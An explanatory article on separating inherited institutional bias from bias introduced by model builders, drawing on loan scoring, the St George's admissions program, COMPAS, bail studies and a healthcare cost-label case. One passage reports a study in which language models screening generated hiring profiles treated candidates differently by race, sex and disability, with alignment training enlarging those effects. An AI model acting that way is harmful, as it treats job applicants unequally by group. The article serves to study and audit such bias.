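# Telling inherited institutional bias apart from bias the model introduces

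## What inherited and introduced harm mean

Lenders, hospitals, courts, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to score people, and use the scores to help decide who gets a loan, extra care, release before trial or a job interview. Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which a computer searches past records for patterns that link what an institution knows about people to a later outcome, then applies those patterns to new people. Groups often fare differently under these systems. A disparity is a measured difference between groups, such as men and women, in how a system scores people, selects them or makes mistakes about them.

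A disparity is inherited when it comes from the institution. If staff treated two groups unequally for years, the records contain that pattern, and any competent model trained on them will reproduce it. A disparity is introduced when the model builders' choices create or widen a difference that a better model of the same records would not have. One system can have both problems, and they need different repairs, because a better model does not correct bad records and cleaner records may do little to improve a badly built model.

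### From a person to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, revised 2021) uses the running example of a bank that wants help with loan applications. The bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay, given circumstances such as her debts, income and job. Whether she would repay is the target, and nobody can observe it on the day of the decision. The designer therefore picks a label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target, and trains the model to predict that label. The bank's files offer at least two candidates: whether a past applicant received a loan, and whether a past borrower paid it back. A model trained on the first imitates the bank's loan officers, while a model trained on the second predicts whether borrowers repay.

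The designer then chooses the input features, which are the facts about each applicant that the model may use, and tidies the data. She might fill gaps in credit histories with estimates, or merge a dozen medical specialities into "physician". She picks a type of model and a measure of error, and the computer finds the version with the smallest error on past cases. The fitted model gives each new applicant a score, here a risk of default between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which the bank refuses the loan. Often a loan officer sees the result and makes the final decision.

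| Step | In the loan example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Would this person repay? | Institution |
| Label | Past loan granted, or past loan repaid | Institution keeps the records; designer picks the column |
| Input features | Debts, income, occupation | Institution records them; designer selects and prepares them |
| Fitted model | A rule from features to predicted label | Designer |
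| Score | Risk of default, 0 to 1 | Designer |
| Threshold | Refuse above 0.5, say | Either, often the institution |
| Human action | Officer accepts or overrides | Institution |

In the 2019 draft of *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag write this path as a chain of functions. X and Y are the features and labels one would ideally have. A function r turns X into the recorded features, t turns Y into the recorded label, and s selects which people end up in the data. Training then produces a function f̂ that predicts the label from the recorded features. Finally, h combines the prediction with outside information, such as the officer's impression of the applicant, to produce the decision.

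The notation shows why one repair cannot replace another. Collecting more records changes s but does not correct a fault in t. If officers graded one group harshly, the new records pass through the same t and have the same fault. Random label errors tend to average out as data accumulate, but errors biased against one group do not.

### Calibration and false positives

Disputes about bias often involve two measures of how a score performs. Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it lends to 100 people in each of two groups regardless of their scores, so it sees every outcome. The numbers are invented.

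| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 20 |
| … of whom defaulted | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People with a low score | 50 | 80 |
| … of whom defaulted | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| All who repaid | 60 | 72 |
| … of whom had a high score | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |

A score is calibrated if a given value corresponds to the same observed risk in every group. This score is calibrated, since in both groups 60% of people with a high score default and 20% of people with a low score do. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, which here means people who repaid but got a high score. A reliable borrower in group A is three times as likely as one in group B to get a high score, and under the bank's normal rules she would lose the loan. Both descriptions of the score are correct, but neither shows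 where the difference between the groups came from.

### Two counterfactual definitions

To ask where a disparity came from is to ask what would have happened if something had been different. That gives two working definitions:

- Inherited disparity is the part that remains when one replaces the model with the best possible fit to the same records and label.
- Introduced disparity is the part that changes when the model's design changes and the records and label stay the same.

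In the table, the bank's model gives a high score to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of 30 points. Say an analyst now trains the strongest model she can on the same records, with the same label and the same threshold, and it flags 44 and 20. Then 24 points of the gap are inherited and 6 are introduced. Writing D for the gap, M for the bank's model and M* for the best fit:

D(M) = D(M*) + [D(M) − D(M*)]

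The first term is the inherited part and the bracket is the introduced part. The bracket can be positive, since some models produce a larger group difference than their labels contain, or negative, when a designer has deliberately or accidentally narrowed the gap.

In practice, M* is the best fit found so far, not the best possible one, so a later, stronger model could change the split between inherited and introduced harm. If two models fit equally well but give different gaps, the inherited part is a range rather than a single number.

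The 24 inherited points might reflect a real difference in repayment, or they might reflect faults in the bank's records. The comparison cannot separate these because it uses the records as the standard. A disparity can also be inherited without anyone having been prejudiced, for example when a hospital happens to hold few records of women. Both definitions cover disparities only up to the model's output, so anything a loan officer adds after seeing the score needs a separate test.

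### A medical school in the 1980s

The standard example of inherited bias predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the first reading of applications. The school rejected three-quarters of applicants at this stage, and about 70% of the rest received offers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to copy them, and adjusted it. In 1979 the program and human assessors both screened applications, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

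The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in November 1986, when he saw questions about sex and ethnicity on an office screen. Collier (2020) recounts in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked the administrator to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. Entering the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian gave 37. Lower scores were better, and the first version would get an interview while the second would be rejected. The 18-point difference matches the weights that IEEE Spectrum gives, 15 points for a non-European name and 3 for being a woman, although the magazine describes them as points deducted.

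Collier changed two fields, held everything else fixed, and found that the score changed, which proved that the program used race and sex. Even a test this well controlled could not prove where the penalty came from, because a program written by a prejudiced programmer and one that faithfully copied a prejudiced panel would both have produced scores of 19 and 37.

For the origin one has to compare the program with the panel. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the British body that then enforced the race relations law, and the commission found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, pointed to the match with the panel's gradings and concluded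 that the software had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Later writers mostly repeat this. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, uses the case to show how biased training data lead to biased output. (Franglen fitted his rules by hand, but for the definitions it makes no difference whether a person or a computer does the fitting.)

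The conclusion is probably right, but the 90 to 95% figure is weaker support than it looks. If the program disagreed with the panel on 5 to 10% of 2,000 applications, it disagreed on 100 to 200 people a year, more than the 60 whom the commission thought might have been harmed. Neither Lowry and Macpherson nor IEEE Spectrum says how often those disagreements favored or hurt women and applicants with foreign names, which we would need to know to tell whether the program added to the panel's bias. The program's design could also have mattered, since someone had to write the rule that assigned applicants a race based on their surnames. Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when Collier confronted him, which may mean that earlier versions of the program carried a heavier penalty.

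Better evidence that the bias was inherited comes from human selectors elsewhere. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, after the scandal. After adjusting for qualifications and some other predictors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form, much as Franglen's program did. The cohort was later and national, so the study cannot show how the St George's panel behaved in 1979, but it does make it hard to believe that the bias began with the software.

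### When the designer picks the label

One common situation fits neither definition well. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a company that wants software to find good employees and has to decide what "good" means. The company could use sales, but in this example it chooses "rarely late". Poorer workers tend to live further from the city centre and have longer commutes, so they are late more often. People with an immigrant background are poorer on average in the example, so a model trained on lateness will mark them down even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

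The time clock records are accurate, and the model may predict lateness perfectly. The disparity is inherited by the definitions above, because it would remain even if the model fit the same records and label as well as possible. Yet inequality in housing and transport entered the hiring decision because somebody chose lateness as the label, and a different label from the same files might have kept it out.

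This fault is called label bias, a gap between label and target that differs between groups. It needs separate treatment because refitting the model doesn't change the label, and collecting more data only adds more accurate timesheets. Label bias can be detected by changing the label while keeping the people and features fixed, then checking whether the disparity changes. The best-known real case is in healthcare, where a model used patients' past cost as the label for their need. Responsibility for label bias can be shared. A designer who picks lateness over sales has made a choice, but if the company only ever recorded lateness, much of the fault is the company's.

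### What lists of sources leave out

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) divides bias into three types. Preexisting bias comes from society and was there before anyone built the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system in a real setting. The first two types loosely resemble inherited and introduced disparity. However, Friedman and Nissenbaum count a designer's own prejudices as preexisting, even when the institution's records contain no such prejudice.

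Suresh and Guttag divide the ground more finely, into seven sources that follow the stages of building and using a model:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they describe is unequal. Software that learns word meanings from old news text links "nurse" with women.
- Representation bias: some people are scarce in the data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China.
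- Measurement bias: features or labels are poor stand-ins, or worse ones for some groups. A factory under stricter monitoring logs more mistakes.
- Aggregation bias: one model covers groups for whom the same reading means different things, as with a blood test for diabetes whose levels vary by ethnicity.
- Learning bias: a modelling choice, such as what error to minimise, makes performance worse for some groups.
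- Evaluation bias: the test data hide the problem. In two face benchmarks, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for something other than its purpose, as when a court takes a score for the risk of reoffending as a guide to the length of a sentence.

This is a good checklist of places to look, but it can't identify which of them accounts for a given disparity. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difficulty with a story. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he adds more women to his data too, but nothing changes. The medical data had too few women, whereas the hiring labels were ratings by people who marked women down, so every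 new record came with another such rating. Both models did badly by women at first, and the two causes could be told apart only after the researcher and her colleague tried to fix them.

Suresh and Guttag also note that their categories overlap, so a single disparity can fall into several of them, with no indication of how much of it belongs to each. One could classify the St George's program as preexisting bias, or as both historical and measurement bias, and still not know how many of those 60 applicants the old panel would have rejected.

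## Choosing the disparity and the baseline

A baseline is whatever an auditor compares the system with, which can be the institution's records, the human process that came before, or the true state of affairs. The St George's program probably added little or no bias compared with the admissions panel it copied, but compared with a fair reading of the same application forms, it may have denied as many as 60 people a year an interview. Both statements can be true because they use different baselines.

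The auditor also has to say which disparity she means. She could compare how many people in each group the system selects, how often it makes mistakes about them, or what a given score means in each group. In the field's best-known dispute, the two sides had largely chosen different disparities. The result can also depend on how she groups the data, since a hiring tool can seem to treat groups equally when she pools all jobs but unequally when she examines each job separately. She can't say how much of a disparity the model caused until she has chosen which disparity to measure and which baseline to compare it with.

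### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using their answers to a questionnaire. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more, which the vendor labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

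| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| … of whom had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| No new arrest, but scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| New arrest, but scored low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

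Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the fourth row. Among defendants with a medium or high score, about the same share of each group was arrested again. This property, called predictive parity, meant a judge could read a score the same way for either group. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. ProPublica answered that predictive parity might satisfy the judges who use the product, but that the situation looked very different to defendants COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals.

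ProPublica and Northpointe both used data in which ProPublica had mishandled the cutoff date for screenings. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this error inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. How much the error matters depends on the disparity chosen. Correcting it changes the figures for how often people with high scores reoffended, which Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica relied on.

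### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's property and ProPublica's complaint are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who get a low score, so the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N people. Write PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Each correct flag then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

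FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor depends only on the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. In Broward County, this factor was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the same share of high-scoring defendants had reoffended in both groups, and the tool had missed the same share of reoffenders in both, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91.

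An invented example with base rates close to Broward's shows what happens when a designer tries to get both calibration and equal error rates. The first two columns use one calibrated score. In the third, the designer has changed group B's scores so that its error rates match group A's.

| | Group A | Group B, same score | Group B, errors equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
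| Reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| High score | 500 | 250 | 460 |
| … of whom reoffend | 350 (70%) | 175 (70%) | 280 (61%) |
| Low score | 500 | 750 | 540 |
| … of whom reoffend | 150 (30%) | 225 (30%) | 120 (22%) |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 75/600 = 12.5% | 180/600 = 30% |
| False negative rate | 150/500 = 30% | 225/400 = 56% | 120/400 = 30% |

In the middle column, the designer cannot choose the error rates. If a high score has to mean a 70% risk and a low score a 30% risk, group B's average risk of 40% requires exactly 250 high scores and 750 low ones, and this mix determines its error rates. To make them equal to group A's, she has to give group B another 210 high scores, but a high score then means a 61% risk in group B and a 70% risk in group A. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

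Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores with any number of values. They required calibration in each group and the same average score in both groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. These three conditions rarely hold together. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share of people who reoffend, p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and x/(1 − y) is undefined.

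Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result doesn't depend on software, so a panel of judges assigning risks by hand would face the same constraint.

A false positive gap like the one in Broward County would appear under any imperfect score with predictive parity, unless the score missed a larger share of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. Moving the threshold would not remove the problem. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a cutoff of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics had preferred to 4. If the county had replaced COMPAS with the best possible fit to the same records, some gap would very likely have remained. That part is inherited by the definitions used here, so an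 error-rate gap alone does not show that the model is at fault.

It doesn't rule out bias introduced by the model either. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Unequal base rates may explain part of this, since a yes-or-no record of new arrests is a crude measure of a person's underlying risk. But COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the regression left out, and some of those might raise Black defendants' scores without improving the prediction. Testing this would require refitting the model with and without those answers.

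Predictive parity is equally weak evidence that a score is unbiased. The base rates in the table are rates of arrest, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest records perfectly and still overstate that group's risk. A gap in error rates can also do harm without any modelling mistake. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high score brings a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high score had added ten days to a defendant's time in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have served about two days more on average than their white counterparts.

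### Three baselines for one model

The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as the choice of disparity. Suppose a city office serves two groups of 1,000 people and uses a model to select who gets extra support. In each group, 300 people need help. The office's files show all 300 in group B but only 200 in group A, where staff have had less contact with residents. The disparity here is the difference in the number of people selected from each group. Before the model arrived, caseworkers selected 180 people from group A and 300 from group B. The model, trained on recorded need, selects 120 from group A and 300 from group B.

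| | Group A | Group B | Gap | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's selections | 120 | 300 | 180 | |
| Baseline: recorded need | 200 | 300 | 100 | 80 |
| Baseline: caseworkers | 180 | 300 | 120 | 60 |
| Baseline: true need | 300 | 300 | 0 | 180 |

The model's selections are the same throughout, yet it adds 80, 60 or 180 people to the gap.

Recorded need is the baseline for judging whether the model made the data's inequality worse. Here it did, and this is called bias amplification, which means that the difference between groups is larger in a model's outputs than in its training labels. But the 80 is not quite the same as introduced disparity. Suppose the best model anyone could fit to these files would select 150 people from group A, because the files hold too little detail to identify the rest. Then the model introduced only 30 of the 80, and a better designer could not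 remove the other 50 without better files.

Using the caseworkers as the baseline shows what changed when the office switched to the model. Support went to 60 fewer people in group A and to the same number as before in group B. For a resident of group A, or an official deciding whether to keep the model, this may be the most useful of the three comparisons. It is a poor guide to causes, however. The caseworkers' gap of 120 was 20 larger than the gap in recorded need, and the model had no direct way to pick up those 20 because the caseworkers' decisions were not the label. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model inherited an institutional bias of 120 and added 60.

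The full shortfall is visible only when true need is the baseline. Of the resulting gap of 180, 100 was already in the files and 80 arose between the files and the model's selections. This baseline is usually unavailable, because most of what the office knows about need comes from its own files.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether the model appears to reduce or amplify the gap. If caseworkers had selected only 100 people from group A, their gap would have been 200, and the model's gap of 180 would be smaller. The office could then truthfully announce that its model had reduced inequality, even if an auditor with access to the files correctly reported that the model had amplified it.

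Totals also don't show whether the model selected the right people. The 300 people it selects in group B may not be the 300 who need help. An auditor who cares about this also has to compare error rates, which again requires knowing true need.

### Measuring the people a model would replace

An institution can measure its own staff's bias before it installs a model, as Amsterdam did with its welfare caseworkers. Most of the detailed research concerns judges who decide on bail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and describes two obstacles to measuring bias. The first is that judges may be pursuing goals other than the one the model predicts, such as punishment, so a decision to jail someone doesn't show that the judge expected a new crime. The second is selective labels. Courts learn what released defendants go on to do, but cannot learn what jailed defendants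 would have done. Estimating the missing outcomes from released defendants who look the same on paper is unreliable if judges jailed the others for reasons not recorded in the file.

Kleinberg and co-authors tackled both problems in a 2018 study discussed in the review. They chose pretrial bail in a place where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which limits the other goals judges might pursue. Courts there randomly assigned cases to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient judges therefore released many defendants like those stricter judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those released are known. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated outcomes under several assumptions about what would have happened if they had been released.

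They found the judges inconsistent. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%, and stricter judges jailed extra people across the range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. In simulation, following the algorithm could cut the crime rate (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities.

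Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, asked more directly how much disparity the judges themselves produced. Their data cover 595,186 cases before 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After adjustment for court and time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The researchers therefore defined discrimination as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

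Nobody can observe that potential in a person who stays in jail. Arnold and colleagues showed that they could get around this with only the average risk in each group, among everyone who came before the court. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants in each group would equal the average for that whole group, because chance largely determines which judge hears which case. No such judge exists, but some come fairly close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. That gave an average risk of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants. They then reweighted the released defendants so that both groups had the same mix of risk.

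On their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62% of the disparity) remained, and 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. When they also adjusted for criminal history and type of crime, the 4.2 points fell by 0.7. They consider that adjustment a mistake for this purpose, because a judge who gives too much weight to a feature more common among Black defendants produces part of the disparity, and controlling for the feature hides it. The estimate depends on extending a line beyond the judges observed, although using curves instead gave similar results over much of the range. It also takes the misconduct data as given, so the 4.2 points don't include any unfairness in who gets arrested again.

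In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the same method to an algorithm for New York bail decisions, with the threshold set to match the city's overall release rate of 73%. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and this gap accounted for 77% of the total disparity in its recommendations. The judges' gap on the same measure was smaller, at 4.2 points.

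This finding is compatible with the simulation in which an algorithm reduced racial disparities, because the two studies asked different questions. The simulation showed what a release rule could achieve, while the 8 points describe how one algorithm treated people of equal risk. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later traced the problem to inputs that differ systematically between groups even among people whose outcomes would be the same. Measuring and removing those differences eliminated the disparity, so training on judges' past decisions did not make it unavoidable. The new algorithms also predicted more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

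Results differ across tools and courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges working alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used points-based tool, and found that the tool had a higher false positive rate. That finding concerns harshness towards defendants in general, not differences between groups, but it is a reason not to assume that software improves on the people it replaces. Reviews of risk tools tend to compare groups by predictive parity. One review of 11 studies found that the tools were mostly about equally valid across racial groups, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

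A larger recent study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), looked at hiring. It gave generated candidate profiles for 177 occupations to 29 language models and compared the results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

| Compared with otherwise similar candidates | Human employers | Language models |
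|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Female candidates | 4% more | 13% more |

Compared with human employers, the models nearly eliminate the penalty for disability, but a 6% penalty remains when the baseline is equal treatment. For ten of the models, Wang and colleagues could also use a third baseline, an earlier version trained only on ordinary text, before its developers trained it further to follow human norms and preferences. That further training made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large and the advantages for female and Black candidates about five times as large. So a developer could say that its model treats disabled applicants far better than employers do, and a critic could reply that the developer's own training increased the penalty against them.

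The human and machine figures are not fully comparable. The employers responded to what they believed were real applications, in experiments that other researchers had run at various times. The models, however, chose among generated profiles that explicitly stated each candidate's race, sex and disability. Some of the difference between the two columns may come from how each group was asked.

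## Testing the prediction target: healthcare risk scores

Many American health systems run care management programs for patients with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments, and help coordinating treatment. The programs are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who most need the extra care. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

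*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Outside auditors usually see only a product's scores, but these researchers also had the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, so they could both measure the disparity and look for its cause.

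### Equal scores, unequal health

The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the software took in a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, her doctor received information about her and a prompt to consider enrolling her.

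The target was the patient's need for care, on the assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. An auditor who only counted selections would have missed this problem and might even have thought the software favored Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile.

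Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The differences were large enough to matter medically. Based on earlier clinical research, the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the gap in long-term blood sugar a 30% difference.

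### The score was accurate about cost

The software's scores were roughly calibrated for cost, the label it was built to predict. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only calibration for cost would have passed the software.

The risk score could be accurate about cost and wrong about health because equally sick patients at the hospital did not all generate the same spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Holding the specific conditions constant reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

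Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A perfect cost model would give the same $6,000 score to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Improving the model's accuracy cannot fix this difference in illness at the same score, because both cost predictions are already correct.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much each possible cause contributed to the spending gap. Insured patients can still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, especially if they are poor. Race may also affect care directly, through a doctor's assumptions or a patient's distrust. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Whatever its causes, the spending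 gap existed before the software scored anyone.

The same ambiguity affects audits by vendors. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare data and reported no indication of racial bias. The value of such a result depends on whether the testers compared scores with spending or with illness, because the care management score would have passed a test against spending but failed one against illness.

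### The label-swap test

The evidence so far fits label bias, but it comes from comparing patients, and something else about the commercial model might have contributed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they trained three new models on the same hospital's records and changed only the label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They left race out of every model's inputs, trained each model on two-thirds of the data, and tested it on the rest.

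Let R be the score from a model trained on one label and R′ the score from a model trained on another. The test compares P(Black | R > t) with P(Black | R′ > t), where the threshold t selects a group of about the same size each time, here the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
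| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The last three columns show the share of each outcome that the selected patients accounted for. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Because the inputs and the training method stayed the same, the new label must have caused that increase.

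Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as similar in predictive performance, which is fair if the differences are measured in percentage points. But in relative terms, the patients chosen by the chronic conditions model accounted for about 40% more of the population's illness than those chosen by the cost model. For a program meant to find sick people, that is a sizeable gain in accuracy as well as a change in who gets in.

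The first row also helps to rule out the possibility that the manufacturer had built a poor model. If it had, a new model trained on cost should have selected more Black patients, but it selected fewer (14.1%, compared with the commercial product's 17.7%). The comparison isn't perfect, because the manufacturer had trained its product on national data and the researchers used one hospital's records. Still, nothing in it suggests that better cost prediction would have helped.

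The study's most quoted figure comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the group above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the line, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The abstract calls this the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which is easy to misread. It is the percentage of the selected group who are Black.)

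The 26.7% from the chronic conditions model is a better guide than the simulation's 46.5% to what a real replacement could do at this hospital. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict, which nobody knows at the time of scoring, so changing the label would not by itself produce that result.

Doctors did little to offset the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Randomly picking as many patients at each score level as the doctors did would have given 18.3%, and the researchers' test found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

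### What the manufacturer did

After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the company then tried to correct the bias by replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

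This is strong evidence about the cause, because the company changed one component and most of the disparity went away in a dataset far larger than the hospital's. It is weaker evidence that patients would benefit. The new label included health, and the company measured success by counting health conditions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The 84% figure also comes from scores in a database, and the study did not follow patients to see whether more of the sick ones got into a program or became healthier.

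### When more information makes the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding an input to a model can worsen its predictions when the label is biased. Designers usually include every input they have, on the theory that useful ones improve the prediction and useless ones do no harm.

Call the target Y and the label Y′. One model predicts Y′ from the inputs X, and a fuller model also uses an extra input Z. Suppose both are the best possible predictions of the label from their inputs. Among people with the same X, let V be the average variance of the fuller model's predictions, which measures how much Z moves them. Let C be the average covariance between those predictions and the target. The theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved then reduces to:

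change in squared error on the target from adding Z = V − 2C

If the label is the target, C equals V and the error falls by V, so extra information never makes the predictions worse. If the label is biased, C can be less than half of V, or even negative, and the fuller model then predicts the target less accurately. In the simplest case, where the fuller model's prediction is linear in Z, a rule of thumb is to leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the label and falls with the target, or the reverse.

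Past medical spending could easily do harm in this way. Two patients may have the same diagnoses even though one spent much more last year. The one who spent more may be sicker in a way the diagnoses don't capture, which would be a reason to keep past spending as an input. Or she may live near a good clinic and see her doctor often, in which case she will probably spend more next year without needing more help.

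To find out which effect was stronger, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the hospital's records without exposing real patients. They trained two models to predict future cost, one using all 150 available inputs and the other using only the 128 that described current health, which left out past spending and demographic data, including race. They then checked which model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

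The smaller model found more of them at every program size tested and enrolled more Black patients. Both models predicted the same biased label, so withholding information had undone some of the harm. The experiment removed past spending and demographics together, so it does not show how much each removal contributed.

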